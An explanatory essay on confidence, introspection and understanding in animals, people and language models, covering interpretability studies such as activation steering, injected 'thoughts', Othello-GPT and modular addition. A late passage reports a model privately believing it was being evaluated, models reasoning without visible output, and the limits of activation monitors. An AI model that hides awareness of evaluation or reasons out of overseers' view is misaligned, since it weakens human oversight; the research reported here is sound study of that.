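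Later experiments made this explanation harder to defend. In 2001 Robert Hampton reported a memory test in which rhesus monkeys saw a picture and later had to pick it out from several. On most trials, they could decline the test and get a less attractive food instead. They had to decide before the test pictures appeared, when there was no hard picture in view to avoid. They did better on tests they had chosen to take than on tests they had to take. They were also more likely to decline when Hampton had shown them no picture to remember.

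In a 2006 experiment, Smith and colleagues gave monkeys feedback only after every four trials and out of order, which made it difficult to link a reward or penalty to a particular stimulus. At least one monkey still declined the trials it found hardest. Nate Kornell and colleagues reported in 2007 that monkeys that had learned to bet on their answers in one kind of task also bet sensibly in another, where they could not rely on the old stimuli.

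Sceptics can still say that the monkeys learned to avoid something internal, such as the faintness of a memory. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argued in 2008 that an animal might have a weak belief and act on its weakness without thinking about the belief. This objection is serious if metacognition requires an animal to represent its own mental states as such, but it matters less for confidence as an estimate. If an internal signal tracks how likely the monkey is to be right, and the monkey uses it in new tasks to decide how much to risk, then the signal serves as an estimate even if the monkey never thinks "I am unsure".

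The same doubt applies to people. In a 1997 experiment by Smith and colleagues, humans and monkeys judged how densely dots filled a box, and both declined trials in much the same pattern. The humans said they declined when they felt uncertain. That may well be true, but a person who had simply learned which boxes to avoid could have given the same explanation because it sounds plausible.

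## Does a language model's stated confidence reflect anything inside it?

Researchers can rerun a language model's computation with one small part changed, which they can't do with a person's thought. They can ask the model how confident it is, record the numbers the network computes while producing its rating, then change some of those numbers and run the same question again. This lets them test the claim that "I'm 90% sure" is merely a phrase that tends to follow certain kinds of answers.

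### Four things called a model's confidence

Suppose someone asks a model what a hare's nest is called, and it correctly answers "form". Researchers can put a number on its confidence in at least four ways. The numbers below are invented.

| Measure | In the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Token log-probability | The network gave "form" a probability of 0.6 (a log-probability of −0.51) | It depends on wording as well as on the facts |
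| Agreement among repeated answers | The model answers "form" in 15 runs out of 20 | A model can make the same mistake every time |
| Stated number or hedge | The model writes "80%" or "probably" | It may be only a phrase |
| State decoded from activations | A program that reads the network's activations puts the chance of a right answer at 70% | The network may not use what the program finds |

Activations are the numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token. Unlike the weights, they change with the text.

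Researchers can't answer any of the three charges of simulation from the model's words alone, because those words are what the critic distrusts. Comparing the words with log-probability and agreement helps test the charge that the report has no matching inner state. Activations allow a more direct test, because researchers can alter them and see whether the rating changes. They also provide some evidence about whether the state arises by the wrong mechanism. None of the four measures shows whether the model experiences anything.

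A model's stated confidence ranges from useless to fairly good as a guide to which of its answers are right. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) had 33 models answer multiple-choice exam questions and state their confidence from 0 to 100. Cacioli measured discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect discrimination. The models scored from 0.50 to 0.81. Twenty of them had also taken a different test, in which they could keep or withdraw each answer, and their discrimination on that test did not predict their scores on this one at all.

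A better score doesn't always mean better self-assessment. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 0.77, up from 0.57 for the older Gemma 3 27B, mostly because it made fewer confident mistakes. It correctly answered 83% of the questions that Gemma 3 had got wrong with high confidence, but it was almost as confident as Gemma 3 in its wrong answers to the rest. By contrast, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was about eight points less confident than Opus 4.1 on the mistakes they shared.

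Hedges are a less precise guide to a model's confidence than numbers might be. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, allowed for the possibility that a model uses "perhaps" in its own way. If it always wrote "perhaps" when 90% of its repeated answers agreed, users could learn what the word meant. Liu and Cohan measured how much agreement went with each hedge for each of 13 models on one set of questions, then used this to predict agreement on others. The average error was between 0.08 and 0.16 for questions from the same dataset, and between 0.12 and 0.29 for other datasets. Models tended to rank hedges in the same order across tasks, but much of this consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. With unhedged sentences left out, the average rank correlation for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from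 0.86 to 0.39.

A loose fit like this could come from a noisy report of a real estimate or from a stock phrase. To tell these apart, researchers have to look at how the network produces the rating.

### Does the model make up the rating when someone asks for it?

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied mainly Gemma 3 27B in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026). They investigated whether the model computes its confidence only on request or stores it while producing the answer, and whether the rating merely restates the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens.

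Their method relies on the fact that a network processing one token can draw on earlier tokens but never on later ones. The researchers showed Gemma a trivia question and the answer it had given earlier, followed by a line break. After the line break came instructions to rate the answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and the prompt ended with "Confidence:". If the activations at the line break already carry the model's confidence, the network must have computed it before being asked for a rating.

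One way to find out is steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to the activations. Kumaran and colleagues took 25 answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and 25 that it had rated "No chance". All 50 were correct, so the groups differed in confidence but not in accuracy. They subtracted the average activations for the "No chance" group from those for the "Almost certain" group to get a pattern for high confidence. Adding this pattern at the line break raised Gemma's ratings, and subtracting it lowered them. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25 of the network's 62. Steering also worked at the final colon, but only in later layers, 30 to 35, as one would expect if the network stores its confidence at the line break and retrieves it to produce a rating. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

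The researchers then tested how much the line break contributes. When they replaced the answer's tokens with an average from other answers, Gemma's ratings fell to the lowest step. They then restored the original activations at a single place, a method called patching. Restoring the line break in layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the token after it recovered none. If a rating had fallen from 0.85 to 0.05, this would raise it to about 0.24. In the opposite test, called noising, they left the answer unchanged and replaced the line break's activations with an average, which disrupted the ratings, but again only partly.

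Those results might mean only that the line break carries information about the answer itself. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues swapped the line break's activations between questions. Activations from a low-rated question lowered a high rating, and the reverse swap raised a low one. Swaps between questions with similar ratings had less effect, although they introduced just as much content from another question. The researchers also stopped the final colon from drawing directly on the question and answer. This changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than a control did, so the network doesn't seem to compute its confidence from scratch at the end.

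Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings. The activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Steering, patching and noising at the token from which the network generates the first word of its answer had no effect on the ratings. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the rating reflects a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

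There is strong evidence that Gemma's rating is neither invented at the last moment nor a restatement of log-probability, but weaker evidence about what it does reflect. The extra 38% could come from anything that affects the ratings, including how obscure the question looks. Despite the extra information, the ratings separated right from wrong answers slightly less well than average log-probability did (0.71 against 0.75 on the measure that Cacioli used). The prompt also began by introducing an answer that the model had given earlier, which may itself lead the model to do some evaluation.

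Kumaran and colleagues say the effects are partial, and they think stored confidence is the main route to a rating but probably not the only one. They got similar results with a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, but adding noise at the line break had no effect in Magistral Small, a model that writes out its reasoning first. In that model, information about confidence was spread over the written reasoning, so the network could still get it from there. They did not test whether an instruction to sound confident changes the stored state or just the words.

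Even so, Gemma's stated confidence in this setting corresponds to an internal state that exists before anyone requests a rating, and changing that state changes the rating.

### Does the model estimate its own chances or everyone's?

An internal state can determine a model's confidence rating and still be a poor estimate of that model's chances of answering correctly. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks covering trivia, general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming, then compared the models with each other. If a model's confidence reflects its own strengths, it should help predict where that model will do better than another.

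They called their measure pairwise calibration. In this invented example, two models each get two of four questions right:

| Question | A says it can answer | B says it can answer | Who is right | Does the more confident model do better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | A | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | A | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | B | Equally confident |
| 4 | No | Yes | B | Yes |

Pairwise calibration ranges from −1 to 1 and is about 0.22 here. It would be 1 if each model had said yes to exactly the questions it got right. If both models' confidence depended only on how hard a question looks, they would say yes to the same questions, or the more confident model would say yes to a few more, and their confidence would not show which of them could answer correctly.

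The real models came close to this second pattern. Average pairwise calibration was 0.037 on trivia and 0.025 on olympiad mathematics, and even these small values mostly reflected differences in overall accuracy. When a strong, bold model and a weak, cautious one give different predictions about whether they can answer a question, the strong one usually predicts that it can, and it is also more likely to be right. Among models of similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared on all but one benchmark.

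A statistical analysis of the yes and no answers supports the same conclusion. On trivia, the models behaved as if they shared one scale of question difficulty and differed mainly in how hard a question had to be before they answered no. The pattern was weaker for law and general knowledge. Answers on mathematics and programming didn't fit a single scale, and Moran and Whiting treat their analysis of those subjects as exploratory.

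The exception was a set of competition mathematics problems. The effect there came from pairs in which developers had trained only one model to reason at length. When Moran and Whiting read the models' output, they found that the reasoning models often solved the problem before saying whether they could. They count this as a confound because they were testing whether models could judge their capabilities without using them.

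Like Nisbett and Wilson, Moran and Whiting compared self-reports with outsiders' guesses. They asked one typical model per benchmark, and two for trivia, for the same judgement 20 times per question. In six of these seven cases, the average judgement of all the models predicted the model's successes better than its own repeated judgements did. On general knowledge, a simple program that used only surface features of the question predicted GPT-4o's successes about as well as GPT-4o did. On trivia, GPT-4o's predictions were clearly better than the program's, so its judgement there drew on more than those surface features.

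### How both findings can be right

Suppose the physics student judges every exam question by how hard it would be for the class. The student's "60%" then comes from a real estimate, and changing the estimate would change the number. But the number won't reflect the topics on which this student is unusually strong or weak. Gemma's stored state could similarly be an estimate of a question's general difficulty. Kumaran and colleagues show that the state affects the rating, and Moran and Whiting's results suggest that such a state may contain little that is specific to one model.

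The two studies also asked different things. Moran and Whiting mostly asked whether a model could answer a question, or could have answered it with less information. Kumaran and colleagues asked how likely a particular answer was to be right. Ratings of finished answers might do better on the pairwise test, because the answer itself is evidence of whether it is right. For example, a student may not know in advance whether they can solve a problem, but may see that a falling time of minus three seconds must be wrong.

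Models that learned from much the same text tend to fail on the same questions, so a shared scale of difficulty is a sensible guide, as Moran and Whiting note. One could therefore object that the pairwise test is unfair to models that resemble each other. But the models' confidence did not follow actual difficulty closely on the questions that mattered. On trivia, the correlation fell from 0.59 to 0.23 when the researchers removed the questions on which nearly all the models agreed.

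This is close to the test that would distinguish imitation from a real estimate. The results are evidence that models don't have much insight into their individual strengths. But their stated confidence could reflect something inside them, because an estimate based on how hard a question is in general is still a crude estimate of a model's own chances of answering correctly.

Moran and Whiting did not test people. Two students of equal ability from the same class would be a fairer comparison than a historian and a chemist, who would pass easily but could do so just by remembering what they had studied, without looking inward. The students are unlikely to score perfectly, given how badly people judge their understanding of zips. But they would probably do better than the models on facts, since each will have come across different things outside class and may remember having done so.

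The reasoning models were disqualified for attempting the questions, but people would do this too. Someone who wants to know whether they can multiply 17 by 24 in their head will often just start multiplying. Excluding such attempts makes sense for finding a low-compute way to choose which model gets a question, but less so for finding out whether confidence reflects a system's own ability, because trying a problem is one of the best ways to learn whether you can solve it. Even so, when both models in a pair were reasoning models, their differences in confidence did not reliably show which would succeed, perhaps because a wrong solution can look as finished as a right one.

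### Can a model notice a change inside itself?

Some researchers have studied whether a model can detect an inner state and report it, which is more demanding than giving a rating that depends on that state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested this at Anthropic by adding the activation pattern for a known concept to a model's activations. For example, Lindsey got a pattern for capital letters by recording the activations for a text in capitals and subtracting those for a control text. Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts" in this way and asked whether it noticed one.

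In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting. It mentioned the injection immediately, before the concept had affected any text from which the model could have inferred it. Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection layer and strength. Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed and may have made up other details, such as how the "thought" felt.

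Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the choice blindness studies. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and then asked about it. The model said the word was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations before that point, the model said the word was intended. People in the choice blindness studies relied on a photograph in front of them to defend a choice they had not made, whereas the model's answer depended on activations inside the network.

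*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how Gemma 3 27B detects disturbances injected into its internal activity. Some of the network's features respond to the disturbance and suppress others that make the model answer "no" by default. The ability appears only after the later stages of training; before them, the model reported injections about 40% of the time whether or not there had been one. Later training may also hide the ability. When the researchers removed an activation pattern that makes the model refuse requests, detection rose from 11% to 64%, with false alarms in 7% of trials. When a model says it notices nothing, it may therefore be partly because it was trained to deny noticing.

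Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that results like these don't establish introspection in a strong sense. For that, they say, the report must depend on something an outsider couldn't get from the input alone, and the model must represent its own states as such, not merely be affected by them. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number gets too large would detect many injections, but few people would say it was examining itself.

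Some earlier experiments fail the first condition. In one, researchers sorted language models' inner states into groups and asked each model to predict the group from examples. The states depended on how the model handled a conflict between its training and the prompt, such as a claim that the capital of France is Rome. Singh and colleagues trained a simple program on the names alone, such as "Paris" and "Rome". It predicted the groups at least as well as the models had, without access to the prompt or the models' later activations.

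Lindsey's experiment meets the first condition, since nothing in the input reveals the injection. But a model could pass by noticing that something is odd, without identifying it as an injection. So Singh and colleagues added trials in which they changed only the text, telling the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had passed a version of Lindsey's test, often reported injections in these trials too. Even with a separate answer option for manipulation through the text, neither these models nor Gemma 3 27B could reliably distinguish it from injection.

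This is a good control, and it weakens the claim that these models monitor their activations. Singh and colleagues don't conclude that models can't introspect. They could not run the test on the Claude models Lindsey studied, because only Anthropic can alter those models' activations.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, used a task that models could not solve from a general sense of oddness alone. They kept the text the same, injected a concept at one of ten positions or not at all, and asked the model where the change was. Across three families of models, they found one small group of components that influences whether the model reports a change and another that helps select the position. So at least some models have information about where the disturbance is. But because the text never varied, the experiment doesn't show that they can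 tell an injection from an odd prompt. A direct answer to Singh and colleagues would have to test models on both injections and odd prompts.

Much of this dispute matters less for confidence than for introspection, because Gemma's stored state, like the monkeys' memory signals, can serve as an estimate without being represented as one. Singh and colleagues' first condition matters more for confidence, because if a simple program could predict a model's ratings from the question alone, we would have little reason to think the model has any special information about itself.

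### Does training make confidence genuine?

Developers can train models to give better reports. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a model with 7 billion weights that learned to name injected concepts, including some not used in training. Singh and colleagues excluded such models from their study because training may install a mechanism for one task without revealing any general capacity.

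The same worry arises for confidence. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained models to attach a confidence score to each sentence of an answer. They sampled several answers to the same question, measured how far these agreed with each sentence, and rewarded scores close to that measure. They also rewarded correct answers, among other things. The models also had to predict how faithful their scores were, and among the better answers, those with accurate predictions counted for more in training.

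Training raised Llama 3.1 8B from 0.60 to 0.84 and Qwen3 8B from 0.54 to 0.83 on a scale where 1 means that stated confidence matches agreement perfectly. GPT-5, without this training, scored 0.61. The training used only 2,000 trivia questions, but the models improved on ten datasets, including mathematics, so they had evidently learned more than which trivia questions deserve a low score. Without the predictions about their own scores, Llama reached 0.77, and Qwen's average fell slightly to 0.51.

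Part of the method improves only how confidence is displayed. Liu and colleagues had a second model rewrite the first model's answers, using a table that matched scores to hedging phrases. A "probably" in the final text is therefore the second model's wording, although it is based on the first model's score.

The scores track how consistently a model gives the same answer, which differs from how often it is right. If a model always calls a hare's nest a "burrow", a faithful score would be 100% even though the answer is wrong. Training may have created a new estimate or connected the model's words to information that was already there. The second is plausible, because Kumaran and colleagues could decode confidence and correctness even at places in the network where changing the activations did not affect the model's ratings. Researchers could test this by decoding the same information before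 and after training and checking whether it had begun to affect the scores.

People can also learn to be better calibrated. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) reports that training or experience can help even children as young as three. If a teacher points out that only 70% of the physics student's "90%" answers are right, the student could switch to saying "70%" every time, and would then be calibrated only in the way that Ana was. Or the student could learn that their answers tend to be wrong when they have to rearrange a formula, and lower their confidence in those answers. Nobody would call this second kind of confidence fake because a teacher taught it.

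A model's stated confidence is genuine if it varies with the model's own chance of being right on new questions, even if that confidence is a product of training. Researchers could test this by pairing the trained model with another of equal accuracy and checking whether the confidence scores predict which of the two will get a question right.

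## Can looking inside a brain or a model settle the matter?

The evidence about people's understanding discussed so far came from things they visibly did, such as explaining, betting or choosing a photograph. In 2006 the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and colleagues reported evidence of understanding in a 23-year-old woman who could do none of these. She had suffered a severe brain injury in a traffic accident five months earlier. She was sometimes awake but followed no commands, and her doctors had diagnosed a vegetative state, in which a patient shows no sign of awareness.

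### Patients who follow commands in a scanner

Owen's team used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the changes in blood flow that accompany brain activity. They asked the woman to imagine playing tennis for thirty seconds, and at other times to imagine walking through the rooms of her house. During the tennis periods, activity rose in a region that helps plan movements. During the house periods, it rose in regions that people use to find their way around. The researchers could not tell her patterns apart from those of healthy volunteers given the same instructions.

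Critics suggested that the word "tennis" might trigger such activity automatically, even in someone who didn't understand the request. Owen's team replied that the activity had lasted the full thirty seconds, until they told her to rest, whereas an automatic response to a word should fade quickly. In 2010 Martin Monti, Owen and others asked another patient to answer questions about his family by imagining tennis for one answer and walking around for the other. He answered five of six questions correctly, including one about his father's name, and the scan showed no clear answer to the sixth. Someone guessing would get all five right about 3% of the time, and an automatic response to "tennis" wouldn't produce the right answer about his father's name.

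The largest study of such patients is *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (2024), by Yelena Bodien and colleagues. Of 241 patients who showed no visible response to spoken commands, 60 (25%) followed commands according to fMRI, scalp electrodes, or both. That share may not hold for unresponsive patients in general. According to the Harvard Gazette's *International study detects consciousness in unresponsive patients* (2024), many participants joined because their families had heard about the research and contacted the researchers.

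Bodien's team also tested 112 patients who could visibly follow commands, and detected a response in only 43 of them (38%). A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a patient doesn't understand. Suppose the tests give a positive result for 38% of patients who understand and, as an invented figure, 5% of those who don't. If a doctor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient understands, a positive result raises that chance to about 88%, but a negative one lowers it only to about 39%.

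These patients show that someone can understand speech without any behaviour that an observer at the bedside could see. It is less clear whether they show understanding without any behaviour at all, because imagining tennis on request is something a person does. Monti's patient was still answering questions, but through a scanner. The researchers could interpret his answers only because they had already scanned people who could speak and confirm what they had been imagining.

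### What makes a signal evidence of a mental state

These studies infer understanding from brain activity on the premise, roughly, that someone who produces the right pattern when asked, and keeps it up until told to stop, has understood the request. Scans alone can't establish this premise, because researchers first had to learn from people's behaviour and reports what the patterns meant. The same limitation applies to any instrument for measuring confidence.

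We can still have reason to trust a scan over a bedside examination. People judged heat by touch before they had thermometers, and the first thermometers were credible because they roughly agreed with touch. Now we trust the thermometer over our fingers when a metal railing feels colder than the wooden bench next to it. But we have more reason to trust an instrument on cases like the ones used to calibrate it. The patients had damaged but human brains, so researchers could look for activity in the same regions as in the volunteers. A language model has no such regions, so researchers can't simply apply the same reasoning to it.

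Even in people, brain activity can be weaker evidence of a mental state than it seems. Neuroscientists often find that a mental state goes with activity in some region. Inferring the state from the activity, called reverse inference, is much riskier because most regions are active in many different states. In 2011 the consultant Martin Lindstrom wrote in *The New York Times* that people love their iPhones. His evidence was that a ringing phone activated the insula, a brain region he linked to love. More than forty neuroscientists replied that the insula is active in as many as a third of all brain imaging studies. If it were active every time someone felt love and a third of the time otherwise, its activity would only triple the odds of love. It would also triple the odds of any other state that always activates it, including disgust.

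Owen's team had better evidence because they controlled the instructions and predicted which pattern should follow each one. A rival explanation therefore had to account for the change from one pattern to the other.

### Features, boards and clocks

Language models should in some ways be easier to study than patients. Keller and Eisenmann point out that we understand the hardware and the program well, but not the procedures that billions of trained weights carry out together. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work these out. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) use its results to argue that models can have three levels of understanding. They take understanding to be a grasp of connections, and each level connects more than the one below it.

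At the lowest level, which they call conceptual understanding, a network connects different appearances of the same thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activations, called a feature, in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the input was its name, a description such as "the colored bridge in SF", a text in another language or a photograph. A single neuron usually takes part in many features, so the researchers had trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few features at a time. The bridge feature reached its highest values only when the input involved this bridge. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model said it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

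The next level is state-of-the-world understanding, which involves connecting features into facts and sometimes keeping track of how those facts change. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. Tracking the board from the moves is difficult because each move can flip several of the opponent's discs to the other colour. Still, almost all the moves the model produced were legal, even in games that began with an opening the researchers had left out of its training.

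Li's team then trained probes, small programs that predict some fact from a network's activations. Linear probes, the simplest kind, did badly at predicting which squares were black or white, although more complex probes made as few as 1.7% errors. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes worked almost perfectly when trained to distinguish "mine" from "yours" instead of "black" from "white". The first linear probes failed because they were trained on the wrong categories, so failing to find information in a network isn't good evidence that the information is missing.

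Beckmann and Queloz's highest level is principled understanding, which replaces many separate facts with a rule that produces them. Their main example comes from another experiment by Nanda and colleagues, who trained a small network on addition modulo 113. In this arithmetic, numbers wrap around after 112, as hours do on a clock, so 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. The network soon got every training example right but did badly on new sums. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. Training also penalised large weights, which favoured compact solutions over a long list of memorised answers.

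The network had learned to treat numbers as rotations. It turns each number *n* into an angle of 2π*kn*/113, where *k* sets how fast the circle turns, and adds two angles with a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*

For the sum *a* + *b*, it gives each possible answer *c* a score of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113). The score is 1 when *c* is the right answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns. One circle isn't enough, as the scores for 55 + 71 show:

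| Possible answer | Score at *k* = 1 | Score at *k* = 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 14 | 1.00 (0.998 before rounding) | −0.61 | 0.39 |
| 30 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 1.58 |

The slow circle hardly separates 13 from 14, and the fast one hardly separates 13 from 30. These two speeds are only an illustration. The network used five speeds, and only the right answer scores highly on all five.

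This network first memorised answers, like the stored table of falling distances, and later calculated them, like the equation. Nanda's team tracked the change by disabling parts of the network at different stages of training. They found that the rotation circuit had formed before accuracy on new sums peaked, and that the final improvement came as training removed the memorised answers. So for a while the network contained a general method that barely showed in its test scores.

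Knowing the mechanism also helps detect rules like quus, which match addition on every sum anyone has tried but differ from it on others. An observer can check whether anything in the circuit would make it switch rules at some number. This check matters little here, because a computer can try all 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, but it would matter for a task with too many cases to test.

Beckmann and Queloz say that the circuit satisfies the main conditions philosophers set for explanatory understanding. It represents how the answers depend on the numbers and uses that representation to work out new cases, but those cases are all of one kind. The network can't explain a sum or use it to work out what time a train will arrive, so if it understands anything, it understands far less than a child who has learned to tell the time.

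### Information that a network contains but does not use

A successful probe shows that someone can read a fact from the activations, not that the network uses it. The physics student's handwriting may reveal that the student is left-handed, but handedness plays no part in working out how far the stone falls. Similarly, *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* reports that the activations in Llama 3.1 8B indicate whether a question has an answer, but that this signal is separate from the model's tendency to decline to answer.

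A probe may also mislead researchers about what a network contains. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots of activity related to the photographs. A scan covers so many points that some will pass a statistical test by chance, and the analysis hadn't corrected for this. Méloux and colleagues warn that probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives.

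Researchers can test whether a network uses some information by changing that information and seeing whether the network's output changes. Li compares Othello-GPT to a crow that overhears people calling out their Othello moves and starts to call out legal moves itself. Suppose the players find seeds on its perch, laid out like the board. The layout might be a coincidence, but if they rearrange the seeds and the crow then calls a move that is legal only in the new layout, it must be using the seeds. Li's team did this to Othello-GPT by changing the activations that represented a disc's colour, and the model then chose moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. Kumaran and colleagues likewise changed a model's stored confidence, and its stated rating changed too.

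Intervening on a feature by forcing it to ten times its maximum puts the network in a state it would never reach by itself, so the result shows what the feature can do but not how much it normally affects the output. The Othello result is more convincing because the researchers could predict which moves the change should make legal.

*When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) is a good example of how much to conclude without an intervention. Lee asked Gemma 3 4B to classify 85 statements, based on 17 philosophical puzzles, as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. For example, one statement described a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle, while its coherent counterpart described a square drawn inside a circle. The model was right only 55% of the time and called 58 statements paradoxical, including 8 of the 17 coherent ones.

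The model's activations were more informative than its answers. Lee trained linear probes to separate coherent statements from the rest and tested them on puzzles not used in training. The probes did best in layer 18, with a balanced accuracy of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. Programs that used only the statements' length or wording scored between 0.49 and 0.54, so the probes had picked up more than simple features of the text. However, every coherent statement was a control Lee had written to accompany a puzzle, so the probes may partly have learned to recognise controls. Lee concludes that the activations contain structure associated with how the model treats inconsistency, but not that the model has a single concept of impossibility or uses this information in its judgement.

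Lepori (2026) asked a related question about how models tell real situations from hypothetical and inconceivable ones. The researchers compared several models' activations for pairs of sentences, such as an improbable one and an impossible one. Brown University's *Do AI language models 'understand' the real world?* (2026) announced the results and answered that "on a basic level, they do". That answer may be acceptable if "understand" only means that the models' internal states differ for possible and impossible events. But a spam filter's internal states also differ for spam and ordinary mail, and few people would say it understands fraud. Lee's more cautious wording is better because it doesn't leave readers to guess which sense of the word the evidence supports.

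### Orbits without Newton's laws

The Othello and modular addition experiments used small networks trained on a single task with exact rules. Other experiments suggest that networks often combine many partial methods instead of learning one principle. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum, while another worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one. Like the shoppers' reasons for choosing their stockings, this explanation did not accurately report the underlying process.

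Othello-GPT doesn't always rely on its board either. Nanda's team found that it seemed to use the board less in the last moves of a game, and suggested that simpler rules of thumb were enough once few squares remained. Beckmann and Queloz accept this, and think it is a mistake to ask how high language models as a class rank on their scale, because one model can use a sophisticated mechanism for one answer and a shallow one for the next.

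The most striking evidence of shallow methods comes from *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), by Keyon Vafa and colleagues. They trained a network of the kind used in language models on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict the planets' positions very accurately. Newton's law explains those orbits by a force between two bodies, proportional to the product of their masses and falling with the square of the distance between them. If the network had learned this law, a little more training should have been enough for it to predict the forces.

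Its predictions of the forces were poor. When the researchers used a program to find the formula that best matched those predictions, the program produced strange equations unlike Newton's, and different ones for different samples of solar systems. The network seemed to have learned separate tricks for predicting positions. Vafa's team also tested networks trained on Othello. These tended to treat different boards as the same if the boards allowed the same next moves, which suggests the networks had learned only what they needed to know about the board to choose a legal move.

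Two objections could be made to this test, but neither shows that the network understood gravity. The first is that predicting orbits doesn't require knowing about forces. Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths accurately decades before Newton explained them, and training on positions alone rewards a network for describing paths without explaining them. The second is that the test depends on what a network learns easily from extra training, which may differ from what it already represents. But a student who can trace a planet's path and has no idea what would happen to a falling stone hasn't grasped what the two have in common.

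People can use rules of thumb and still understand a subject. The student may know the formula for free fall and also remember that an object falls 44 metres in three seconds. If the teacher asks about the Moon, the student can go back to the formula. To show the same of a model, researchers would have to show that it has a general mechanism and that this mechanism takes over when the shortcuts fail. They have come close to showing this for modular addition, but not for anything as broad as physics.

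### How far interpretability reaches in 2026

Developers have become less hopeful about explaining a whole model. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into components and describing how they interact. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now favours research that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, which it explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

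Even so, the need for internal evidence is growing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so its written output may reveal less about how it reached an answer. Anthropic already monitors its models with tools that translate activations into words, but Lindsey doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

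*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool. One copy of the model turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed, without saying so, that it was being evaluated.

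A good reconstruction shows that the description carries information about the activation, but it doesn't guarantee that the words have their usual meaning. The two copies could in principle come to use "bridge" as a code for something else. Training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings in other ways, for instance by changing the prompt. The access problem therefore applies to the tool too, since its descriptions need outside evidence just as the student's reports do.

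Some researchers are more optimistic. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable without a second network to untangle them, even in models with trillions of weights. Cammarata blames much of the earlier confusion on the design of one old image-recognition network. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense, but after ordinary design improvements, at least 99% did. If Cammarata's working hypothesis is right, researchers may be able to trace far more of a model's reasoning than they can now.

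Researchers would still have to decide which mechanisms amount to understanding. They already know most of how the modular addition network works, yet a critic can accept every detail and still deny that it understands addition. The critic might object that the network can't apply the sums to anything, that it feels nothing, or that it has the wrong kind of wiring, as some structural theories of mind hold. More detail about the circuit won't answer any of these objections, but a larger network that could apply its sums to clocks and train timetables would answer the first.

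## What does a failure show about what a system lacks?

A language model may explain free fall correctly and then get an easy question about a falling stone wrong. Many people take this as proof that the model never understood its explanation. They are slower to conclude the same about a physics student who makes this mistake, since the student may have slept badly or misread the question. Psychologists have long had to decide when a mistake shows that someone lacks an ability, and their methods can help with models too.

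### Competence and performance

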